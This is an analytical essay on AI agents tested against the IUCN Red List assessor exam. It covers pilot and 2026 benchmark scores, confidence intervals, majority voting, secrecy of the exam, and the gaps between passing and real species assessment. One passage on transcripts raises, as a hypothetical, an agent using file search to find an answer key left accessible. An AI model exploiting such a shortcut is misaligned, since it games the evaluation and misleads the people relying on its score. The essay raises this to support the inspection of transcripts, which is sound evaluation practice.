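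Chance alone could explain the six-point gain after the instructions changed, because the first average came from only 125 answers and the second from 200. The instructions were also revised after the wrong answers were known, so if some of the same questions came up again, part of any gain may have been specific to them. Even after eight passes in a row, an agent with 86% accuracy would still fail about one exam in twenty.

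At a demonstration in Cambridge, audience members asked whether the agent needed such a large model and how well it would do from memory alone. Their questions led to two further experiments.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sonnet with the guidance documents | 86% |
| Haiku, a smaller model, with the documents | 61% |
| Sonnet without the documents | 59% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Without the documents, the average score fell by 27 percentage points, or almost seven questions per exam. A score of 59% is about 15 correct answers, four fewer than needed to pass.

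The Guidelines are public, so Sonnet's training data very probably included them or text about them. Sonnet had evidently learned much of their content, but not enough of the details. A model working from memory tends to use the ordinary meaning of a word like "location", while one that can search the text may find IUCN's definition.

Having the documents wasn't enough either. Haiku could search the same files and still scored only about as well as the larger model did from memory. To use the manual, a model has to recognise which rule a question is about, find it, and apply it to the numbers. A fair number of human candidates probably fail for the same reason, even with the Guidelines open in front of them.

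A chatbot without the Guidelines and an agent with them may score further apart than a fail and a comfortable pass, even when both run on the same model. This is the most useful result of the pilots for anyone thinking of using AI on real assessments.

By February 2026 the agents were also citing the official guidance in their answers, as Weisz (2026) reported in *Can Agentic AI Accelerate IUCN Red List Assessments?*, a talk at Cambridge. Assessors can use these citations to find the relevant passage in the Guidelines and check whether an answer is correct. Madhavapeddy had suggested that trainee assessors could learn from the agents, and the citations make them more useful for this because a trainee learns more from a worked answer with its source than from the category alone.

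### The 2026 study

The pilots covered models from only one company, and chance could have strongly affected their results. For the 2026 study, Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark of 101 exam questions, about four times as many as one exam has. They tested several leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as open-weight models on local hardware. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest.

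A larger set of questions reduces the effect of luck. One lucky guess adds four percentage points to the score on a single 25-question exam, but about one point on a set of 101 questions.

They also had each model answer every question five times, because its answers can vary. A language model's output is partly random, and an agent's search may take a different path each time. With 101 questions, this produced 505 answers per model.

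Graders can score those answers in two ways. Mean accuracy is the share of correct answers, averaged over the attempts. For a majority vote, the graders mark only the answer that the model gave most often to each question.

Suppose an agent answers a question about the number of locations five times, giving four, four, six, four and five. If the accepted answer is four, the agent earns 60% of the credit under mean accuracy and full credit under the majority vote. If the accepted answer is six, it earns 20% under mean accuracy and nothing under the vote. Voting corrects occasional slips, but not a misunderstanding that the agent repeats on most attempts.

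Mean accuracy and the majority vote both differ from the rule for human candidates, for whom only the best attempt counts. A person who fails twice and then passes gets the same certificate as one who passes at once. Mean accuracy is stricter than this rule because it includes the bad attempts. The majority vote is more generous than a single attempt when the agent is usually right, but each answer takes five times as much computing.

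The team has published its evaluation framework and analysis code and archived every run on Harbor Hub, a website that stores records of agent tests. Each record includes the full transcript, which shows the steps the agent took to reach its answer.

Transcripts matter more for agents than for ordinary chatbots. A reader can see whether the agent found the right passage of the Guidelines or reached the right category through faulty reasoning. A reader can also check for shortcuts that wouldn't show up in the final score. For instance, an agent with file search might find an answer key if the tester had left one accessible.

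The preprint's tables link to each model's transcripts, but the archives are private. They contain the exam questions and accepted answers, which the Red List Unit requires the team to keep confidential.

### Why the questions are secret

The exam the unit uses to certify assessors is open-book. If the questions and answers were on a public website, candidates could look them up without breaking any rule, and passing would no longer be evidence of competence.

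Keeping the exam secret also makes the AI results more reliable. If an exam and its answers are in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling them. This problem, called leakage or contamination, makes a model look more capable than it is, because it won't do as well on questions it has never seen.

Weisz considered the problem early on, for a different test. In *AI to Accelerate Red List Assessments*, a plan for the wider project, he proposed developing AI tools on assessments from before 2024 and testing them on those from 2025 onwards, using only models whose training data ended before the test period. That works for assessments because IUCN publishes new ones every year. It helps much less with an exam that has been running for years, because developers trained all the current models after the exam began. The practical alternative is to keep the questions off the internet.

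The protection isn't complete, because thousands of people have taken the course and any of them could have posted exam questions or discussed them on a forum. Weisz's first account of his pilot included an example. Candidates who use a chatbot during the exam may paste questions into it, and some companies train their models on users' conversations, depending on the settings. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, and what happens to them depends on the company's terms.

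There is some evidence that leakage didn't matter much, at least in 2025. A model that had memorised the answers shouldn't have needed the Guidelines, yet Sonnet failed without them. The models in the 2026 study are newer, so this evidence applies to them less directly. Testing them without documents would be a good check, but a high score could mean either that the exam was in a model's training data or that the model had learned the Guidelines better than its predecessors.

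Because the exam questions are secret, outsiders can inspect the code but can't rerun the same test. Researchers who want the questions or the transcripts have to ask the Red List Unit, which decides case by case.

That is more access than many confidential benchmarks offer, but readers still can't judge the questions for themselves. They can't see how many require reasoning about an awkward case and how many require only a definition, or whether the models' mistakes cluster in one topic, such as counting locations, where an assistant's errors would do the most harm.

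They also cannot check the answer key, and an exam on a manual that keeps changing could easily contain an outdated answer. Until 2022, for example, assessors could list a species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation work. IUCN then dropped that option, as Akçakaya and colleagues explain. If the key still had the old answer, an agent that read the current Guidelines correctly would lose the mark. There is no sign that this has happened, but when a model gets nearly everything right, even one or two faulty questions would account for much of its apparent error.

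Outsiders can roughly check the result by enrolling in the course for free and taking the exam, which shows them 25 questions. Weisz began this way. It is unclear whether the unit would let them copy the questions for an experiment, and one exam gives only an approximate score. An agent that gets 90% of all questions right would score between 84% and 96% on most exams of that length. That is precise enough to detect a greatly inflated result but not to rank two good models.

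The Red List Unit could make checking easier without disclosing the whole exam. It could retire a dozen questions, publish them with their accepted answers, and let the team release the matching transcripts. Specialists could then judge whether the questions resemble the decisions they make in real assessments.

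## What the agents scored and what the scores mean

Claude Opus 5, the best model in the 2026 study, answered 96% of the exam questions correctly on average and 99% by majority vote over five attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash, running on one desktop Mac Studio, averaged 81% and got 87% by majority vote. Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues give scores for only these two models in their abstract, but they say that several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI "reliably" clear the 75% pass mark. The best average in the pilots a year earlier was 86%.

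The percentages are easier to interpret as counts. A majority vote gives one answer per question, so a score of 99% must be 100 of the 101 questions correct, and 87% must be 88. Mean accuracy covers all 505 answers, so it gives the number of wrong answers to within about two.

| Model | Wrong answers, out of 505 | Questions wrong by majority vote, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 20 | 1 |
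| Qwen3.8 Flash | about 96 | 13 |

The abstract doesn't break the errors down by topic, but these counts indicate a fair amount about what kind they were.

### How much the choice of questions matters

Any exam contains only some of the questions IUCN could have asked. A model that is good at questions about generation lengths and bad at counting locations will score higher on an exam with more of the former. Its score is therefore an estimate of the share of all possible exam questions it would get right. Statisticians express the uncertainty in this estimate as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 such exams.

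The textbook formula for the interval works badly near 100%. It would put the upper end of Opus 5's majority-vote score at 101%. Wilson's method avoids this. For a share p of n questions answered correctly, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

- the centre of the interval is (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- the distance from the centre to either end is z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Qwen3.8 Flash's score of 81% is equivalent to 82 of 101 questions correct. Its interval is centred on 80.0% and extends 7.6 points either side, from 72% to 88%. The interval for Opus 5, at 97 of 101, runs from 90% to 98%.

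Opus 5 is therefore safely above the pass mark, regardless of which questions it got. Qwen3.8 Flash probably is too, but the lower end of its interval is below 75%. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 75% would still get 82 or more of 101 questions right nearly one time in ten.

Qwen3.8 Flash's interval should be based on the 101 questions rather than all 505 answers. Asking a model the same question five times gives a better idea of how it does on that question, but not of how it would do on others. Counting every answer as separate evidence would shrink the interval to between 77% and 84%, entirely above the pass mark. The interval based on 101 questions is slightly too wide, because the repeats remove some randomness, but it is much closer to the right width.

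All of this assumes that IUCN has more exam questions than these 101. If it draws its exams only from these, there is no wider set to generalise to, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. Over five attempts, that randomness can shift Qwen3.8 Flash's average by three or four points at most. Its true accuracy on the exam would then be at least 77%, a clear pass.

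The abstract does not state whether the 101 questions are the whole bank. Each exam has 25 questions and 101 is not a multiple of 25, so Weisz may well have pooled several exams and removed the repeats. Suppose he pooled eight, as many as Claude Code took in the December pilot, and found 101 different questions among the 200. The bank would then contain only about 120 questions, because a larger bank would have produced fewer repeats (with a bank of 1,000, over 180 of the 200 would have been different). If the bank is that small, the benchmark covers most of it and the intervals above are far too wide. But this is guesswork about how he built the benchmark. The Red List Unit could settle the matter by stating the size of the bank, without revealing any questions.

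### The chance of passing one exam

Candidates answer 25 questions, not 101, and need 19 correct answers to pass. If a model has the same chance p of getting each question right, its chance of getting exactly k right is C(25, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 25. Its chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities for k from 19 to 25.

At 81% accuracy, Qwen3.8 Flash would have an 82% chance of passing an exam. Like human candidates, it could try again, and its chance of passing at least one of two exams would be about 97%. If the 101 questions are the whole question bank, its chance on a single exam is higher, up to 86%, because an exam without repeated questions is less likely to contain unusually many questions that the model gets wrong.

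The uncertainty about its accuracy matters more. If its accuracy were 72%, the lower end of the interval, it would pass only 42% of exams, and at 88% it would pass 98%. A model with an accuracy of exactly 75%, the pass mark, would pass 56% of the time, so models that clear the pass mark can differ a good deal in how often they would pass.

IUCN's advanced exam for trainers and Red List staff has a pass mark of 90%. The last column of the table assumes that this exam also has 25 questions of similar difficulty.

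| Model and scoring | Score | 95% interval | Chance of 19 or more out of 25 | Chance of 23 or more out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, single attempts | 96% | 90–98% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Opus 5, majority vote | 99% | 95–100% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, single attempts | 81% | 72–88% | 82% | 12% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, majority vote | 87% | 79–92% | 96% | about 35% |

The two models differ much more on the stricter standard than on the ordinary one. Opus 5 would usually qualify as a trainer, at least on this exam, but Qwen3.8 Flash usually would not, even with voting. The last column is arguably the most relevant for choosing a model to check other people's assessments, since IUCN requires more of the people who do that job.

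Majority voting does help Qwen3.8 Flash on the ordinary exam. Its majority-vote interval lies entirely above 75%, so an assessor who can run the model five times per question has one that passes with some margin.

### Why voting helped less than it could have

Suppose each of the five attempts at a question had an independent 81% chance of being right. The chance of five right answers would be 0.81⁵, or 35%, the chance of exactly four would be 41%, and the chance of exactly three would be 19%. In each case the right answer has a majority, so the vote would be correct on about 95% of questions. The figure would be slightly higher because two right answers can also win if the three wrong ones all differ.

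Qwen3.8 Flash scored 87%. If its errors were independent, its vote should have been wrong on about five questions, but it was wrong on 13. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests. Some questions must therefore be much harder for the model than others, and it must repeatedly make the same mistake on them.

A question lost by vote has at least three wrong answers and at most five, so the 13 lost questions account for between 39 and 65 of the roughly 96 wrong answers. An eighth of the questions therefore produced between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the errors. The other errors were on questions that the model usually got right, so voting removed them.

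More attempts would probably not help much. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain. Correcting it requires changing the model's input, such as the instructions or the passage of the Guidelines it is given.

The evidence of repeated mistakes is much weaker for Opus 5. If its errors were independent, 96% accuracy would make the vote right more than 99.9% of the time, and the vote would lose about 0.06 questions per test on average. It lost one, which would happen by chance in about 6% of tests, so this is only suggestive. Most of Opus 5's 20 or so wrong answers must have been slips, since a single question can account for five at most.

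The one answer marked wrong might reflect a real misunderstanding, but the question could equally have been ambiguous or had an outdated accepted answer. Anyone with the transcripts could probably tell which within a few minutes.

### When five runs agree

An assessor who uses an agent on a real species has no answer key. The assessor could instead run the agent several times and trust it when the answers match, but how well this works depends on the model.

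If Qwen3.8 Flash's errors were independent, five matching answers would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. But its errors aren't independent, and the published scores fit two very different pictures:

- In the worst case, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times to each of the 13 lost questions, and its other 31 errors fell on 31 different questions. It would then have been unanimous on 70 questions and right on 57 of them, or 81%. That is no better than its average, so unanimity would tell the assessor nothing.
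- In the best case, each lost question drew three wrong answers and two right ones. The model was then never unanimously wrong, and five matching answers were always correct.

The share of unanimous answers that were right is presumably somewhere between these. Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues could calculate it from their archived runs and publish it without revealing any questions. It would be more useful than either headline score to anyone planning to use a small local model.

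By the same worst-case calculation, at most one of Opus 5's unanimous answers was wrong and at least about 83 were right. So at least about 99% of its unanimous answers were correct.

When five runs of either model give different answers to a question, at least one answer is wrong, and a person should check the question. With Opus 5, this would have meant checking no more than about 20 of the 101 questions by hand, which is manageable.

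Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. An agent that always measured area of occupancy on a 1 km grid, instead of the standard 2 km grid, would get the same figure in all five runs, and it would be too low. A second model from another company might use the right grid, and the disagreement would reveal the problem, but models trained on similar text can share a misunderstanding. It is safer to have a person read the passage the agent relied on.

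### Are the agents better than people?

The abstract compares the models with the pass mark, not with human candidates. IUCN chose the pass mark as a standard, so it does not show whether the typical assessor scores 76% or 95%.

The only public human score is Weisz's own 80%, from *Can Claude Code pass the IUCN Red List Assessor Exam* (2025). In *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* he called Claude Code's 86% "far better than I can do", but the two scores don't justify that claim. A candidate exactly as good as the agent would score 80% or lower on more than a quarter of exams. Weisz's 20 correct answers out of 25 give an interval from 61% to 91%, which is too wide to establish how good he is, and one person's score can't establish how good assessors are in general.

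Even a precise score from a newcomer would be weak evidence of how well the botanists and herpetologists an assistant would support, some of whom have decades of practice, would do on the exam. They might do better because they have applied the definitions to real species, or worse if they have picked up habits that differ from the current Guidelines. Weisz also scored his 80% with ChatGPT's help, so it can't serve as the human score in a comparison between people and models.

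Jaffer and Madhavapeddy, two of the preprint's authors, have worked on a study that properly compared AI with human experts. Imperial College London's *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions* lists them among the researchers who tested AI on Conservation Evidence, a database of studies on which conservation measures work. Six members of the database's team took the same 45-question exam as the AI systems and had to find the source document for each answer, according to Imperial College London's *AI Assistants to Transform Conservation*. Those six knew the material exceptionally well, so they were a demanding benchmark, and the researchers concluded that AI could compete, depending on how they set it up.

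A similar test on the Red List exam would need perhaps ten or twenty experienced assessors to answer the same questions with the Guidelines but without AI. Timing them would also be useful, because if they scored 95% but needed three hours, an agent with the same score could still save them a lot of work.

Existing exam scores may be an easier source for a human baseline. Thousands of people have taken the exam since the course went online, and the website grades it automatically, so IUCN presumably has their scores. A useful baseline would be the average score on first attempts, including failures, which a list of passing scores would leave out. Attempts from before late 2022 would be best, since hardly anyone had a chatbot to help them then. The main weakness is that some of those candidates were students who never went on to assess any species.

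Until someone publishes human scores on this exam, the claim that Opus 5 beats human assessors is plausible but unproven. Opus 5 scored 96%, which leaves people little room to do better, and I would be surprised if most candidates came close to that on their first attempt. Qwen3.8 Flash scored 81%, which could easily be above or below what human assessors score.

### Models released since

The models in the study were already out of date when the preprint appeared. Four weeks earlier, in early October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, a ranking of models on professional work, already included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 also has a successor, Opus 5.5. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which tests agents on long tasks in banking, law and consulting, Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% and Opus 5 scored 65.8%, each with a margin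 of about five points. The two ranges overlap slightly, but the 7.7-point gap is slightly larger than the combined margin of about seven, so the improvement is probably real.

More models followed in November, including Gemini 4 Neon and GLM 5.4 (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*). Qwen4 Max, from a newer generation of Qwen, is also available and appears in D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters*, which tests models as referees of fantasy role-playing games.

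A journal version of the study will lag further behind. Madhavapeddy (2026) reported in *plan-26-48* at the end of November that editors had quickly rejected the paper more than once as out of scope, without sending it to reviewers. The rejections were about the paper's subject and have no bearing on the scores.

Retesting the largest models would add little because Opus 5 got only one question wrong under majority voting. A better model could gain at most that one question, and none if its accepted answer is wrong. Small open-weight models could improve much more. If a newer one that runs on a desktop computer scored 90%, the lower end of its interval would be about 83%, and it would pass roughly 99 exams in 100 without voting.

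## What passing the exam leaves untested

Even a perfect score would leave most of an assessor's work untested. Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exam "only a capability floor", a minimum that an assistant should meet. A model that fails with the Guidelines open should not be used in real assessments, while passing shows only that a model is ready for a harder test.

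IUCN wrote the exam for people, and a pass is better evidence that a person can assess species than that a model can. A herpetologist who knows how IUCN defines a "location" can usually also read a survey report, notice that the surveyors went in the wrong season, and phone whoever was in charge. The exam doesn't need to test those skills in people, but a language model that passes may lack them. Models are often excellent at one task and poor at another that people would find easier, so each skill needs its own test.

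### From an exam question to a real species

The hypothetical forest frog described earlier would make a good exam question. The question would state its range, population, rate of decline and number of locations, all measured as IUCN defines them, and the answer key would contain one category. A real assessor might start with this instead:

- eleven museum specimens, three of them labelled only with the name of a district
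- a 2008 survey that counted calling males along streams
- a 2023 survey by a different team, in a drier month, that heard fewer
- satellite maps of forest loss
- an email from a ranger who thinks he has heard the frog in a fifth forest, 60 km from the others

Every figure in the exam version depends on a decision about material like this. To estimate the number of mature individuals from a count of calling males, the assessor needs a sex ratio and a guess at how many males were silent. The drop between the surveys could mean fewer frogs or just less rain. If rain explains the drop, there is no estimated decline and the frog no longer qualifies under C1. If the ranger is right, the polygon around the frog's sites could easily grow past 5,000 km², which is too large for Endangered under B1.

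Even with both changes, the frog stays Endangered under B2 as long as it still occupies less than 500 km², because it has five locations and is losing its habitat. But its code changes from B1ab(iii,v)+2ab(iii,v); C1 to B2ab(iii). An assessor who accepted both surveys without question and never saw the email would reach the right category for mostly the wrong reasons, and would get full marks on an exam that asked only for the category.

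Some evidence isn't written down until somebody asks for it, so a literature search done beforehand can't find it. *Connecting Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches in Environmental Observing* (2021) describes how Evangelista and colleagues interviewed 195 herders and farmers in Somaliland in 2016 and 2017. The researchers showed them photographs, recorded where 38 wildlife species did and didn't occur, and combined the answers with satellite data to map potential ranges.

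Weisz's biggest concern in *AI to Accelerate Red List Assessments* is that AI can't do fieldwork or talk to local people and experts. *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context* (2026) similarly says that tools that look things up can't replace "measurements that never happened", and monitoring is concentrated in North America, Europe and East Asia.

An agent working alone cannot phone a ranger to ask what he heard in the field, which is a decisive objection to using it that way. The objection is much weaker for an assistant, because a person can phone the ranger and give the agent the notes. The agent then has to give them the right weight, as one man's belief about an animal call he heard in the dark. It would be hard to write an exam question that tests this judgment and has a single accepted answer.

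### From a pass to a competent assessor

Anyone who takes a 96% exam score as evidence that AI can assess species is relying on several claims at once:

1. *The agent answers nearly all the exam questions correctly.* The 2026 study establishes this for the best model.
2. *It gets them right by applying the rules.* This is likely, given how much the guidance documents helped in the pilots, but a score can't confirm it. A specialist who read fifty of the private transcripts could.
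3. *It can extract the same quantities from raw sources.* To test this, somebody would have to give it survey reports and compare its figures with an assessor's.
4. *It can find the sources.* In the pilots, the agent only had to search official guidance that Weisz had already put in a folder.
5. *It weighs thin or conflicting evidence sensibly.* An answer key is a poor test of this, since human assessors often disagree even when they have identical data.
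6. *It can do all of this for one species without losing track.* In the pilots, each question was a separate short task.
7. *Assessors who use it do better or faster work than those who don't.* Only a trial with assessors can show this.

Long tasks are harder than one would expect from exam scores because errors accumulate. If an assessment takes twenty separate judgements and an agent gets each one right 96% of the time, it will get all twenty right only 44% of the time. At 81% accuracy per judgement, that falls to 1.5%. These figures overstate the problem, since many errors wouldn't change the species' Red List category and an agent can catch some of its own mistakes.

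Still, agents show a similar gap on long professional tasks in other fields. In Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, which ranks agents on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.6% but passed only 43.4% of the tasks. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%.

Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues suggest using agents to check the quality and consistency of draft assessments, a more modest use that depends on fewer of these claims. The draft already contains the evidence, so the agent doesn't have to find it, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of the reviewer's time.

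### What models remember about species

Uryu (2025) concluded in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* that language models "consistently failed at conservation reasoning", which seems to conflict with the exam scores. In August 2025, he tested five models (GPT-4.1, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4, and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 21,955 species that IUCN had assessed in 2022 and 2023. The models received a species' name and had to answer from memory.

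| Task | Average score | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, from kingdom to family (multiple choice) | 94.9% | GPT-4.1, 96.9–99.5% |
| Threats, from a list of 12 broad types | 46.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% |
| Countries where the species lives | 45.6% | GPT-4.1, 53.4% |
| Red List category | 27.2% | GPT-4.1, 42.8% |

The models did best on Data Deficient species, naming the category correctly 49.1% of the time, and worst on Near Threatened ones (9%). For the three threatened categories, they were right 18–24% of the time. They also did better on familiar animals, getting the category right for 50.8% of mammals, compared with 33.5% of amphibians and 19.3% of plants. Their average score across all the tasks was lowest for fungi, at 45.8%, compared with 62.3% for vertebrates.

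Always choosing the most common category, which requires no knowledge of any species, would have scored 32.2%. The models' average was lower, although Uryu writes that it "exceeded" this baseline, which must be a mistake. GPT-4.1 beat the baseline, but the other four models averaged only about 23%.

Uryu reports that most errors were between neighbouring categories, such as Endangered and Vulnerable, and that the average distance from the right category was 1.03 steps. This suggests that the models could roughly estimate how threatened a species was. But the reported figures are inconsistent. With 27.2% of 109,755 responses correct, about 80,000 were wrong. Uryu counts 2,862 cases in which a model labelled an Endangered species Vulnerable, which is less than 4% of those errors. He reports this as 21.2% of all misclassifications, which would put the total at only about 13,500.

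The prompt may explain the difference. Uryu told the models to output "null" if they couldn't determine a species' status. A null would lower the accuracy score, but it wouldn't count as mistaking one category for another. If nulls account for the whole gap, the models declined to answer about 60% of the time and were right over two-thirds of the time when they answered. This is speculative, but a count of the nulls would be useful, because a model that declines to answer is much safer for an assessor than one that guesses.

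Two of the threat figures also seem inconsistent. Uryu reports that 90.3% of responses included at least one correct threat, but that on average the models named only 2.9% of a species' threats. There are only 12 types of threat, so a response with one correct threat has named at least a twelfth of the species' threats, and the average has to be at least 7.5%. He may have used different scoring methods for the two figures. The paper is good evidence that the models remembered little about most species, but its details about how they went wrong are less reliable.

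None of this contradicts the exam results. Uryu's models had to recall a category that IUCN had already published, without any population figures, ranges or trends to apply the criteria to. A botanist with a list of 9,800 plant names and no books would also do badly. Exam questions supply the facts about a species, and the agents can look up the rules. Uryu also told his models to output only a category code, so they could not write out their reasoning, and he excluded models designed to reason step by step.

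Some of the wrong answers may once have been correct. If IUCN had moved a species to a new category in 2023, a model could have given the old category because it was trained on years of earlier text.

*Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similar weaknesses in two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models were about 20 percentage points better than simple baselines at predicting whether a species was present at a location, but only about 10 points better than random guessing at classifying threats. Their range maps were poor, with "only a third of the mean F1 score". F1 combines how much of the mapped range is correct with how much of the true range is on the map. Extent of occurrence and area of occupancy are both calculated from maps, so an inaccurate map can put a species in the wrong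 category.

Both studies give good reason not to rely on a chatbot's memory for a species' category, range or threats. An AI assistant for assessors should look up the published assessment and the distribution records instead.

### Whether the limit is architectural

In the abstract, Uryu attributes the poor category scores to "inherent architectural constraints, not just data limitations". Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that learns patterns in how words occur together. Uryu argues that transformers struggle to apply numerical thresholds, such as those separating Endangered from Vulnerable. If he is right, giving a model more documents shouldn't help much.

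*Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* reports pilot experiments in which Sonnet failed without the guidance documents and passed with them. The model was the same both times, so its architecture can't have caused the failure. Opus 5's score of 96% also suggests that architecture isn't the obstacle, but it is weaker evidence because Anthropic doesn't publish the details of its models' designs.

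An assessor needs the right answer, and it makes little difference whether the network or a script compares a number with a threshold. Uryu could reply that agents get around the limit by using tools, and he may be partly right. An agent can make the comparison in a line of code, while his models had to produce a category directly.

His discussion is also more cautious than the abstract, attributing the pattern to differences between the tasks "rather than deficiencies of individual architectures" and linking the weak results for fungi to a lack of training data. A fair test of the architectural claim would be to give the models the population and range figures for the same species, hide the categories, and see whether the models could work out the categories.

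Uryu recommends that people keep control of applying the thresholds, reconciling conflicting evidence and assigning the category. The exam results weaken his case on thresholds but have little bearing on conflicting evidence, where his advice still looks sensible.

### Finding the right document

Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it depends on a search to find evidence. In this study, mentioned earlier, ten models and six experts answered 45 questions about the Conservation Evidence database. The experts averaged 94.8%. With the best search method, the models scored between 86.7% and 97.8%, and only the lowest-scoring, Llama 3.1 8B, was significantly worse than the experts. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

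The experts took a median of about two minutes and twenty seconds per question, while the models answered almost instantly once the search was done.

The researchers also gave the models a larger set of 1,867 questions, which nobody had checked by hand, and varied the documents they received. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best model:

| What GPT-4o received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 69.8% |
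| Two documents from a keyword search | 83.2% |
| Two documents from a search by meaning | 86.1% |
| Two documents from a combined search | 90.2% |
| The right document and an irrelevant one | 94.4% |
| The right document only | 95.3% |

A keyword search misses documents that use different words for the same thing. A search by meaning converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The combined method takes the top five results from each search, and a small language model then picks the best two. This method found the right document for 83.2% of the questions, compared with 75.2% for meaning alone and 61.8% for keywords alone.

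The better search method raised GPT-4o's score by seven points, while switching from GPT-4o to the next-best model, Llama 3.1 70B, lowered the score by only about two. Anyone building an assistant for assessors should therefore put at least as much work into the search as into the choice of model.

The Red List exam is close to the easy end of that table, because the answers should be in a few official manuals. The search in Iyer and colleagues' study was harder because it covered 2,250 documents, but each question still had a known source. An assessor's agent has to search the scientific literature without knowing whether the paper it needs exists. If it finds no survey of a beetle, there may be none, or the agent may have missed one in a regional journal.

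Iyer and colleagues call their exam a "plausible upper bound" on performance and expect models to do worse when they have to write free text or combine several sources. Even the experts named the expected source less often (87.8%) than they answered correctly. The researchers think this was because documents in the database overlap, so a related one could also contain the answer. A right answer with the wrong source is a bigger problem on the Red List than on the exam, because a reviewer must be able to check where each figure came from.

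After finding a paper, the agent still has to copy the data correctly. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy in retrieving records of Philippine land vertebrates from text, and a time saving of more than 90%. However, accuracy was very low for some groups. Coordinates were less often exactly right, though more fell within 1–5 km of the correct place.

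A 5 km error in a record's location is too large for measuring area of occupancy on a 2 km grid. If an agent misplaces a duplicate record by that much, a species known from two squares appears to occupy a third. Its measured area rises from 8 km² to 12 km², and it no longer qualifies as Critically Endangered under criterion B2.

### Whether the knowledge reaches the user

An agent could have all these skills and still not help the people who use it. Medicine has better evidence on this than conservation does. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a description of a medical problem, listed the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+),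 and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the group without chatbots. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without chatbots.

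In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66–73% of all conversations, but many users then left it out of their answers. Scores on medical licensing questions didn't predict these failures. In several cases, a chatbot scored over 80% on questions about a topic, while its users scored below 20% on the corresponding problem.

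An assessor could make the same kind of mistake. If she tells an agent that a frog lives in four places but doesn't mention the threat, the agent can't determine the number of locations and may use four anyway.

But that study tested members of the public, not assessors, and its chatbots date from 2024. Users with some training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. But full expertise doesn't guarantee a larger benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

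Assessors would probably do better than the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study, especially if the agent read the draft and its sources instead of relying on the assessor's summary. Measuring how much better would require a trial with assessors.

### A blind reassessment

A full version of the test Weisz proposed, on assessments newer than a model's training data, could work like this:

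1. The Red List Unit selects about 200 species whose new assessments have passed review but aren't public yet. If they were public, an agent with web access could simply look up the answer. The sample includes plants, fungi and invertebrates as well as vertebrates.
2. The assessors put all their evidence for each species in a folder, including emails and field notes, and remove anything that reveals the new category.
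3. The agent assesses each species three times, in separate runs. It gets the key figures in one run, the folder in another, and only the species' name and a literature search in the last.
4. A second team of human assessors works from the same folders without seeing the first team's results.
5. Specialists review all the drafts without knowing which ones came from an agent.

Comparing the separate runs would show where an agent goes wrong. If it matched the assessors' category for 95% of species when given the figures, 75% when given the folder, and 50% when it had to search, it would know the rules well but have trouble both reading evidence and finding it. Only the run with the figures resembles the exam.

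The testers should score the category, the criteria and the evidence separately. For the category, they would record how many steps a wrong answer was from the right one, since confusing Vulnerable with Endangered is a smaller error than confusing Least Concern with Endangered. By checking the criteria code, they would catch drafts like the frog's, which have the right category for the wrong reasons. For the evidence, they would check that each source exists and supports the figure attached to it, and that the agent missed nothing important.

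Testers would also need a simple baseline, as Uryu's results show. If nine out of ten reassessments left a species in the same category, a program that always copied the old category would score 90%. The sample should therefore include many species that changed category, and the testers should report the results for those species separately. First assessments are useful too, because they have no old category to copy.

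The second human team is needed because the reviewed assessment isn't a perfect answer key. If the two human teams agreed on 75% of species and the agent agreed with the first team on 73%, the agent would be about as consistent with the first team as another group of people. Without the second team, 73% would look like failure. The reviewers could then examine the disagreements and decide which draft was better supported.

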